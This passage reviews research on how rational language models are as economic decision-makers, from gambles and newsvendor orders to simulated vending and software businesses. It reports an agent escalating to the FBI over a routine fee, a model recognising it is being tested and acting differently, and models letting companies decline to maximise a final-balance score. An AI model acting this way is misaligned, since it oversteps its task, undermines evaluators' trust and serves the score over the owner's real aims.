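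The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is $2^n, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The number of possible tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by proposing that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption, someone with $1,000 in savings should pay at most about $11.

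Most models also offered small sums. With the temperature (the randomness setting) at 0.7, 26 of the 28 made a finite bid, and the median bid was $10. The researchers had excluded models that could not work out the expected value, so an inability to do the math does not explain the low bids. When the researchers asked for the expected value first, 23 models still made a finite bid.

A low bid could come from weighing the risk or from a habit of giving modest answers to questions like this. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues changed the game in four ways and checked whether the models' bids moved in the same direction as people's usually do. The last column shows how many models bid the mathematical limit at temperature 0.

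| Change | Human-like response | Mathematical limit | Models at the limit (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game stops after 20 tosses | Bid less than in the original game | $21, the new expected value | 25 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 to spend | Bid more per play than in a single play, but less than $100 | $100 per play, the whole budget | 15 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | Bid more with more money, but not all of it | All the money available | 13 |
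| A low-, middle- or high-income job | Bid more with a better-paid job | An unlimited bid | 0 |

Stopping after 20 tosses makes the game worse for the player, who wins the same as before if heads comes up within 20 tosses but otherwise gets about $1 million instead of at least $2 million. Nobody who wants more money should pay extra for the shortened game. At temperature 0.7, however, 26 models bid at the limit for it, while the median bid for the full game was $10. At least 12 models must therefore have bid $10 or less for the full game and $21 or more for the shortened one. Huang and colleagues label the $21 bids "computationally rational", and each is correct as a calculation of expected value, but it contradicts a bid of $10 for the full game.

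Bidding the limit can also be reckless. A player who pays $100 for each of 100 plays loses money more than 97% of the time, because breaking even almost always takes at least one prize of $8,192 or more. Someone who cared only about expected value would still accept those terms, but a business owner who could go bankrupt would not.

The job test is weaker evidence about rationality, because a job title does not state how much money someone has and ignoring it is defensible. At temperature 0, only four models raised their bids with the income of the assigned job. The researchers also took their human-like patterns from earlier literature rather than running the same prompts on people. Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" increased the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 and left 65% of the patterns unchanged.

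### One order before demand is known

The newsvendor problem is closer to running a shop. A seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will want. Unsold units are worthless afterwards, and the seller misses any sales beyond the order. Suppose each unit sells for p and costs c. One more unit earns p − c if a customer wants it and loses c if nobody does. Ordering more is worthwhile until the chance that demand falls within the order reaches

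(p − c)/p.

Operations researchers call this ratio the critical fractile. In a standard version of the problem, the price is 12 francs and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3 francs, the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75, and the best order is 0.75 × 300 = 225 units. If a unit costs 9 francs, the ratio is 3/12, or 0.25, and the best order is 75. Neither order equals the average demand of about 150, because running short and overstocking have different costs.

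People order too close to the average in both cases. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small LLaMA-8B for 15 rounds at a time, with feedback on demand and profit after each round. They compared the models' orders with people's orders in a 2000 study. The profit columns below show what a fixed order of each size would earn per round on average, in francs.

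| | Mean order, cost 3 | Expected profit | Mean order, cost 9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 980 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −60 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 896 | 158 | −24 |

With cheap stock, GPT-4 did slightly better than people and gave up less than 4% of the best possible profit. With expensive stock, it would have done better by ordering nothing, because any order above about 151 units loses money on average at that cost. All three models ordered more than that. When the cost tripled, the best response was to cut the order by 150 units. People cut their mean order by 43, and GPT-4 cut its mean order by only 7.

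The models' explanations often mentioned a "balance" between too much stock and too little. After a round with high demand, GPT-4o once ordered 230 units when the best order was 75, and described this as balancing profit against inventory risk. In further tests where demand skewed low, GPT-4o came within 4 units of the best order at both costs. But the best orders there were 165 and 135, so a seller who always ordered near the average would have come almost as close.

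Liu and colleagues also gave the models the formula. GPT-4o then applied it almost perfectly, but GPT-4 sometimes adjusted the result, as in "The formula suggests an order of 225, but I adjust to 210". The paper lists this answer under the high-cost condition, where the formula gives 75, so either GPT-4 also made an arithmetic error or the label is wrong. LLaMA-8B misapplied the formula, in one case by multiplying average demand by the wrong ratio.

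The paper attributes the biases to the models' architecture because they persist when the formula is available, but GPT-4o's results are evidence against this. The study also compared only three models, which differ in training and size as well as architecture, so it cannot show which difference mattered.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, ran a newsvendor test on somewhat newer models. They measured anchoring with a factor α, defined by

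order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

An α of 0 means the best order, and an α of 1 means staying at the average. In the low-cost condition, GPT-4.1 scored 0.405 and GPT-4o scored between 0.925 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which means it moved from the average away from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, showed no anchoring. GPT-4's mean orders in the earlier study correspond to an α of about 0.57 with cheap stock and 1.33 with expensive stock.

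The two studies disagree about demand chasing, the habit of moving an order towards the last round's demand even though each round is independent. In one condition of the earlier study, by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o moved towards the last demand every time after its largest errors, while people did so about 17% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found less demand chasing in models than in people. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured it. Zhao and colleagues used the correlation between orders and previous demand, whereas Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change, so an adjustment of one unit counted as much as one of 50.

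In *AIM-Bench*, an instruction to reason slowly and deliberately improved the α of Qwen2.5-72B from 0.70 to about 0.26. Describing the problem in terms of costs rather than profits did not reverse the models' attitude to risk, so the framing effect from Kahneman and Tversky's questions did not appear in these inventory decisions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's success did not carry over either. *AIM-Bench* also includes the beer game, in which four players at different stages of a supply chain order from one another. Small changes in customer demand often grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. The researchers measured this growth by dividing the variability of orders at one stage by the variability at the stage below it, so a ratio of 1 means no amplification. Gemini had the worst ratios of the five models, at 19 and 29. It could place a single order correctly when the prompt stated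 the distribution of demand, but it could not handle a chain of orders that depended on other players.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest models in these newsvendor tests are from 2025, with no results seeming to have appeared yet for models released in 2026. Those newer models would probably do much better when the prompt gives the price, cost and distribution, since most models in the St. Petersburg study found the $21 expected value exactly.

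### Copied text or a failed calculation?

A model could show a human bias because it learned from text what people do, or because it failed to work out the right answer and fell back on a simple rule. In the first case, its answers should follow whatever human behaviour its training or prompt describes. In the second, its errors should shrink when it is given the method.

The invented currencies are the clearest evidence of copying, because the models had no other reason to prefer Tenits. The harm done by the summary of prospect theory also suggests copying. Copying explains the newsvendor results less well, because a model that imitated people would order about 134 units of expensive stock, but GPT-4 ordered 175. GPT-4o improved when given the formula, which suggests it had not been doing the right calculation before.

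Calculation errors cannot explain all of the models' failures. The four-step procedure for expected utility did not help on questions about preferences, perhaps because it left the model to choose its own utility function. In the St. Petersburg game, the models gave contradictory bids even though they could do the arithmetic.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether models that choose like people do so for the same reasons. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Like people, the models chose the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a treat rather than a routine replacement. The researchers tested a theory that people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. They could measure both effects in ten of the models,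 and found them together in only 26% of the combinations of model and description, so the models' choices mostly shifted without the change in priorities that would explain the shift in a person. All ten still chose the premium version less often when its price rose and more often when its quality improved, which shows that they were not choosing at random.

Models may calculate when the prompt leads to a definite number, and otherwise give the kind of answer that usually follows such a question, such as a modest bid or a "balanced" order. This would fit most of these results and explain why limiting the St. Petersburg game to 20 tosses raised so many bids to exactly $21. Nobody appears to have tested the idea directly. A test could vary how easy the calculation is while keeping the gamble and the human behaviour described in the prompt the same.

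## Do the choices change when only the wording, persona or format changes?

The choices often change. Language models rarely give contradictory answers to similar questions in the same format, but their answers can shift when someone swaps the order of the options, rewrites the prompt or asks for a price instead of a choice. In a 2026 experiment on four recent models, choices and prices conflicted about 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest.

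A rational chooser ignores any feature of a question that changes neither the payoffs nor the goal, a requirement decision theorists call invariance. Andrews describes it as foundational because tests such as GARP assume that the chooser has preferences over the options themselves. If a model prefers one basket under one description and a different basket under another, it has no single set of preferences to test.

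Some changes in wording or order should matter to a rational chooser. A shop owner who tells an agent to be cautious is giving it information about the goal, and a supplier may list its best product first. Researchers therefore mostly test invariance with bare gambles, where the order of the options carries no information. They have varied the wording, the order of the options, the answer format, the model's persona, and whether the model chooses between gambles or prices them.

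### Six checks on a choice of portfolio

The economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster ran the widest set of checks, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and in standard deviation, a measure of how far results spread around the average. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

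| Check | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the 12 models (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Switches at some point as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
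| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal odds | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C joins the list | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models responded sensibly to return and risk, which Buchanan and Foster call the economic content of the choice. But the models did badly on the last two checks, which changed only features that should be irrelevant.

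Those low scores are less serious than they look. On the last check, a score of s means that the odds between A and B changed by a factor of 2/s − 1. The lowest score, 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, corresponds to a factor of about 15. But a model that favours A by 100 to 1 and then by 1,500 to 1 picks A almost every time in both cases. Always choosing the first of two identical portfolios doesn't lower the payoff either.

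The order of two different options can affect a model's choice when neither is clearly better. Buchanan and Foster showed seven of the models each pair of portfolios twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. It happened in 14% of cases when the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive by the model's own standards.

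Portfolios that are equal by the model's standards may be far from equal for its owner. The researchers summarised each model's ranking with the score

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more risk aversion. The estimated β was positive for all 12 models and ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. With a β of 0.004, a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% scores 4.5, and so does one that returns 8% with a standard deviation of about 28%. If position tips the choice towards the first portfolio, an owner who wants the highest average return loses 3 percentage points.

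### Rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the same seven models with a compact list in place of full sentences. All seven still preferred portfolios with a higher return and less risk, but some changed how much risk they would accept. The β of Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral, fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. With the original wording, the model ranked a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% above a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, but the compact list reversed its estimated ranking. Gemma 4's β barely changed, from 0.0045 to 0.0044.

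Asking four small models to explain their reasoning before answering made their position bias stronger. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the first portfolio as if it had returned about 4.5 percentage points more when the model gave no written reasoning, and about 14 points more when it did. All four models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger reasoning models that businesses now use.

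A model can learn to ignore position, at least in the kind of choice it was trained on. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a preset β, with penalties for favouring a position. For each of two targets, the trained model's β came within 0.0001 of the target and its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to at least 0.98.

### The same auction in two formats

The form of the answer can affect choices even when the best strategy stays the same. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, because the bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder who offers $25. If the highest competing bid is $20, the bidder pays $20, the same as if they had bid $30. If it is $28, the bidder loses and misses a $2 gain.

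An ascending auction can apply the same rule. The price rises step by step, and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The last bidder left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the two formats using items worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder.

| Model | Average gap from true value, sealed bid | Average gap from true value, rising price |
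|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low in the sealed format, whereas people usually bid too high. When the price rose instead and each decision was a simple yes or no, every model's shortfall shrank. Setting out the possible payoffs in the instructions roughly halved the errors, while prompts to think about the other bidders' beliefs made play worse overall.

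Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, because more capable models already bid close to the true value and had little room to improve. The format effect in this auction is therefore probably small for the newest models. That would fit the 2025 replication of the budget test, where the larger models' scores stayed steady across formats.

### Do personas make a model less consistent?

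Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave the budget tasks of Chen and colleagues to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model played a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no specialty. The basic agent had an average CCEI of 0.916. The economist's was 0.298 and the biotechnology expert's 0.127, both far below the score of about 0.72 for random choices in the original tasks.

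The comparison is weaker than these averages suggest. The basic agent had 99 GARP violations in 100 runs, so the model was already inconsistent without an expert role. A later version of the basic agent had 70 violations and an average of 0.850. Wen's figures also conflict if the violation counts are the number of runs with a violation. For the GPT model in the original study, Wen gives 3 violations in 100 runs and an average CCEI of 0.873. The 97 runs without a violation would each score 1, so the average could not be below 0.97. For the biotechnology expert, 12 runs would score 1 and the 88 with violations would have to average less than 0.01. Scores that low would require prices that differed about a hundredfold between tasks. Either the counts mean something else or the calculations contain an error.

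In the 2025 replication, by contrast, personas shifted apparent tastes in other games but did not significantly change consistency. The type of persona could explain some of the difference. Wen's expert personas had professional priorities, such as biosafety and regulatory compliance, that have no clear meaning when dividing points between two goods, so the model may have interpreted them differently from one task to the next. An occupation alone is a less likely cause, because the replication's personas also included occupations.

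The models also behaved differently before they were given personas. The large models in the replication may have followed a simple formula that no persona changed, while o1-mini had no consistent rule. A fair comparison would give both kinds of persona to the same model. Until someone does that, the replication should get more weight because of the doubts about Wen's figures.

A persona or tone can also shift a model's attitude to risk. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a 13-question risk-tolerance test that financial planners use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. The model was following its instructions, so invariance does not apply. For a business owner, a few adjectives in a system prompt may determine how much risk an agent takes.

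The same study checked whether any standard utility function could predict the models' choices between two lotteries. The best one predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices but only 60% of a small DeepSeek reasoning model's, which is not much better than guessing. A single risk-aversion number is therefore of little use for describing a model like that.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

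In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a contradiction now known as preference reversal. Suppose a safe gamble offers a 90% chance of $5 and a risky one offers a 30% chance of $15, so both have an expected value of $4.50. Many people choose the safe gamble but would ask a higher price to sell the risky one. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but someone who prefers the safe gamble should also put the higher price on it.

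The 2026 experiment mentioned at the start of this section tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for this pattern. It used 28 pairs of gambles and three prompt formats, with 10 answers to each question. Every question went to the model in a separate session, so no model saw its other answers.

The experimenter measured how often a model's choice between two gambles would conflict with the prices it gave them if choices and pairs of prices were matched at random. If a model chooses the safe gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 30% of the time, the conflict rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

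| Main prompt format, average of four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safe gamble, priced the risky one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the risky gamble, priced the safe one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflicts that no matching of the answers could remove | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would have a conflict rate of 50%, so the first row alone is weak evidence. But coin tosses would split the conflicts evenly between the two directions, and the models' conflicts mostly went in the same direction as people's. The last row also rules out randomness as the main cause. More reasoning cut the total by almost 18 percentage points but the unavoidable part by only 7, so much of the improvement came from less random answers.

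The models' answers were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was better in every way, but they became inconsistent when one gamble had better odds and the other had a bigger prize. Psychologists explain the same pattern in people as a shift in attention: a question about price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. The same could be true of models, or they could have learned the pattern from texts about the human experiments. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

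### Nudges and everyday dilemmas

A nudge steers a decision by changing how the options are presented, without changing what they are worth. One common nudge is to describe an option as the status quo. Horton and colleagues found that, much like people, all the models they tested were less likely to choose an allocation the further it was from the one described this way.

Zheng (2025), in *Memory and Generative AI*, found that a model made riskier financial decisions after it was shown unrelated images with positive emotional content. The model could update its beliefs correctly from the evidence, so the images affected how it acted on those beliefs.

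Agents will encounter nudges like these even if no one intends it. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* that agents increasingly make purchases and other decisions in environments built for people. Online shops are full of default options and "most popular" labels.

A model's attitude to risk can also differ from one kind of test to another. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 547 people and 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The tests were surveys about everyday risks, choices between lotteries and sure payments, and real dilemmas, such as whether to pay to train for a new career. For the dilemmas, another model compared replies in pairs and picked the one that advised taking more risk.

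Models that described themselves as risk-takers in the surveys gave riskier advice on the dilemmas, but their lottery choices did not predict their advice. The pattern was similar for the advice people preferred, and the tests that predicted people's preferences predicted the models' behaviour even more strongly.

This makes lotteries a poor guide to how a model will handle risk elsewhere, but it does not show that the models broke the invariance requirement, because a consistent person could treat the risks of a career change and a $20 lottery differently. The surveys may have done better because their questions, on matters such as moving to a distant city, were similar to the dilemmas. Fish and colleagues measured advice, though, and an agent that advises caution might still take risks when it controls the money.

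### Turning a contradiction into a loss

Suppose an agent prices the risky gamble at $6 and the safe one at $4, but prefers the safe one when choosing between them. A trader who owns both gambles can offer it three trades.

| Trade | What the agent then holds | Change in the agent's cash |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the risky gamble for $6 | Risky gamble | −$6 |
| It swaps the risky gamble for the safe one | Safe gamble | −$6 |
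| It sells the safe gamble for $4 | Nothing | −$2 |

Each trade matches a preference the agent has stated. The trader ends up with both gambles and an extra $2, and can start over. After 100 rounds, the agent has lost $200.

The preference-reversal experiment does not prove that this would work on its four models. It measured selling prices, but the first trade requires the agent to buy at the same price. If the agent would pay only $4 for a gamble that it would sell for $6, the trader makes no profit.

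The textbook money pump, as Gustafsson (2022) describes it, exploits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles seem to be uncommon in language models. Most of the models in Buchanan and Foster's study had transitivity scores above 0.95. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found violations only in those tuned for chat. A trader would probably do better by switching between choices and prices than by looking for a cycle within one format.

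Philosophers disagree about how much money pumps prove. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* disputes the common claim that a theorem shows agents with inconsistent preferences must be exploitable. An agent that sees where the trades are leading could refuse the next one. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, however, Gustafsson argues that some money pumps work even on agents that look ahead. For a language model, refusing in time also depends on memory, because a model that meets each offer in a new session cannot see that the trades are leading it back to where it started.

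A Dutch book does the same thing with beliefs. It is a set of bets that each look fair by a person's stated probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a set exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. In one especially inconsistent set of answers, a small loss had a 40% chance, a small gain 38.33%, and one or the other 81.67%. A trader could buy $1 bets on the small loss and the small gain for 78.33 cents in total and sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents.

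The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar of bets for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' forecasts differed much less in accuracy. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, naming the company made the answers less consistent, and adding a news headline made them much less consistent. Details with no bearing on the return could make the answers about ten times as inconsistent.

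An earlier model had the same problem. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognise that two sentences meant the same thing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for this problem separately, because the rules of probability can't be applied if a model assigns probabilities to descriptions instead of events.

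Andrews also cites a 2025 conference paper in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper built both Dutch books and money pumps against language models. These results show that the models' answers are exploitable in theory. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected, so their "profits" only measure inconsistency. No published study appears to have run a money pump on an agent with a real bank account.

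### Why wording may matter more in a running business

Changes in wording probably do more harm in a business than in an experiment, but none of these studies tested this by rewording the messages to an agent running a business and comparing its profits.

In an experiment, a researcher can present the options in both orders and average the answers, but an agent running a business usually reads a supplier's offer once, in the supplier's own words and surrounded by other text. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* notes that many exchanges with AI assistants are closer to open-ended conversation than to a narrowly specified task. Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent, so an inbox full of complaints, jokes and sales pitches could also make an agent's decisions about stock less consistent.

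An agent running a shop also switches between choosing and pricing when it picks which of two products to stock and then decides how much to pay for each. If it behaves like the models in the preference-reversal experiment, it could, without anyone tricking it, choose a snack that sells steadily but agree to pay more for a novelty item that sells rarely, though at a high margin.

Customers and suppliers can make wording effects more harmful because they choose the wording. Accidental changes would push some decisions one way and some the other, so the errors would partly cancel out. But a supplier who finds that "your usual order" works better than "a new order" will keep using it, and the errors will then all favour the supplier. Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, but without a neutral version of the same requests for comparison, we can't tell how much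 the phrasing contributed.

The portfolio results suggest that the damage is limited. An option's position never led a model to choose one with both a lower return and more risk, and position mattered most when the model was nearly indifferent. If other changes of wording work the same way, each affected decision would usually cost a business a little margin. A large loss would require a very long series of such decisions or another kind of mistake.

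## What happens when a model runs a simulated business for months?

Recent language models usually make money in simulated vending businesses, but most still do worse than simple rules written in advance. In simulations of a supermarket and a software company, many models lost most of their starting cash or went bankrupt. The clearest success came in October 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ran 20 simulated vending machines and finished with almost one and a half times as much money as a standard stock-control rule.

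These simulations score an agent on its final cash or assets, so they mainly test how well it achieves a goal. Some also record what the agent checked before it acted, which helps distinguish poor economic judgment from poor record-keeping.

### What a simulation adds to a single choice

In the newsvendor experiments, the prompt included the price, the cost and the distribution of demand. An agent that runs a simulated shop has to find most of this out. To learn the cost, it must find a supplier and ask for a quote. It has to infer demand from its own sales, which understate demand when stock runs out. If 20 customers want a drink and a vending machine holds 12, the agent sees only 12 sales. If it takes 12 for the demand, it will order 12 again and sell out again, which will seem to confirm its estimate.

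Results also arrive late. In *CEO-Bench*, where the agent runs a software company, a research project takes days or weeks, and customers may leave long after the decision that annoyed them. By then the agent may have changed its prices and advertising too, so it can't easily tell which change drove them away. It also can't spend the money it put into the wrong project on a better one.

Even a reliable agent will make some mistakes over a long run. Suppose it gets each decision right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no error in 300 decisions is

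0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. At 99.9% reliability, the chance rises to 74%.

The 5% figure makes long tasks look nearly hopeless, but a business doesn't need a perfect record. At 99% reliability the agent makes three errors on average, and if each costs 1% of the year's profit, it loses about 3%. It can also repair many errors, for instance by lowering a price that it set too high. Suppose a mistake puts the business off track, and each later decision brings a chance r of getting it back. In the long run, the business leaves the track as often as it returns:

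0.01 × (share of time on track) = r × (share of time off track).

It is therefore on track for r/(r + 0.01) of the time. This share is 91% if r is 10%, meaning a repair takes ten decisions on average, and 50% if r is 1%. Doubling the chance of repair raises this share as much as halving the error rate.

The 5% figure is too low an estimate of the chance of survival if some errors aren't fatal. But treating errors as independent can make the estimate too high, because one false belief can spoil every decision that depends on it.

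### A small mistake that ended the business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models on the first version of the vending simulation. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for its location and had at most 2,000 messages to run the business. A second agent did the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. The score was net worth, which includes cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

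Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini came second with $907. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's daily sales and found that weekends were busier. In its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476.

The failures usually started when a supplier's e-mail gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to stock the machine, but this failed because the goods arrived later in the day. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem.

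In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. The account still held $476. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool requests in ordinary sentences, which the program couldn't carry out. One run of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after more than 800 messages, when the model noticed that the delivery e-mail was dated later than its attempt to restock and went back to selling.

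The original mistake cost these businesses a few hours. They failed because the agents' chance of repairing it was close to zero.

Lack of memory doesn't seem to explain this. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of their history, but Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. The low correlation is weak evidence on its own, because an important fact can drop out at any time after the memory fills up. But two models stopped selling before their memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. The delivery mistake didn't require forgetting either, since the agents had the expected date and misunderstood what it meant.

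### Scores on Vending-Bench 2

The second version of the simulation, also from 2025, keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee but lasts a simulated year. Besides dishonest suppliers, the agent now has to deal with reliable suppliers going out of business and customers demanding refunds. Andon Labs also gave it better tools for notes and reminders.

The score is now only the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. This is a large change, because only one of the ten runs by the two best models in the first version ended with more than $500 in cash. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

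| Model | Average bank balance after one year | Share of the $63,000 human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | under 0.1% |

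GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026. By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. Record scores have risen almost linearly, by $822 a month. The leading score is still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Epoch AI quotes as the estimate for a strong human strategy. At that rate, closing the gap would take almost five more years, but progress may not stay linear.

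The cost of running the models makes little difference to the top results. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees of $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol over one simulated year. After those fees, Astra would have about $14,700 left and Sol about $14,300.

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers by haggling or looking elsewhere.

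Claude Fable 5.2 placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Some of this suspicion was correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. Its reluctance to take risks only partly explains its low score, but a model may run the business differently if it suspects a test than if it believes its customers are real.

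### Larger businesses

Running the software company in *CEO-Bench* involves more kinds of decisions than running a vending machine. The agent has to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients for 500 days. The simulator contains 26 groups of customers with different budgets and standards. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they accept at its price. The agent can't see these minimums, so it has to infer them from subscriptions, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, so a product that once met them gradually falls short.

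The researchers ran 16 models three times each. The models date from before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

| | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
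| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 |
| Fixed rule | – | $15.76 million |

Only the top three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with, and none matched a fixed rule that used no language model. Four of the 16 models went bankrupt in every run. Reporting the best run also overstates how well the erratic models usually do. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs failed at around day 190, so its average final cash was about $3.8 million.

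The three successful models earned their money in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early, then let the number fall to zero and kept the cash. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and had no customers left by day 420. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the last week and continued revising its plans. Because only the final balance counts, letting a company decline can be rational near the end of the simulation, though it would make little sense for an owner who wanted the company to last.

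The program used to run the model also made a large difference. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse inside their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where they took fewer steps per simulated day. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, using real grocery records. Each product has five possible suppliers, whose quality shows up only in returns and customer reviews. The agent starts with 30,000 units of currency, which would cover 50 days of rent at 600 a day.

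Four of the seven models tested lasted only 58 to 73 days, and a fifth lasted 130. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed all 180 days, with final net worths of 24,351 and 10,121. Both finished below the starting budget, so no model made a profit even in its strongest run, the only one the researchers reported.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, also uses vending machines, but the business is much larger. Each agent runs 20 machines in factories, campuses, housing blocks, shops and offices for 180 days, with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. New stock takes about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The fine for selling an expired item is 1,000 yuan.

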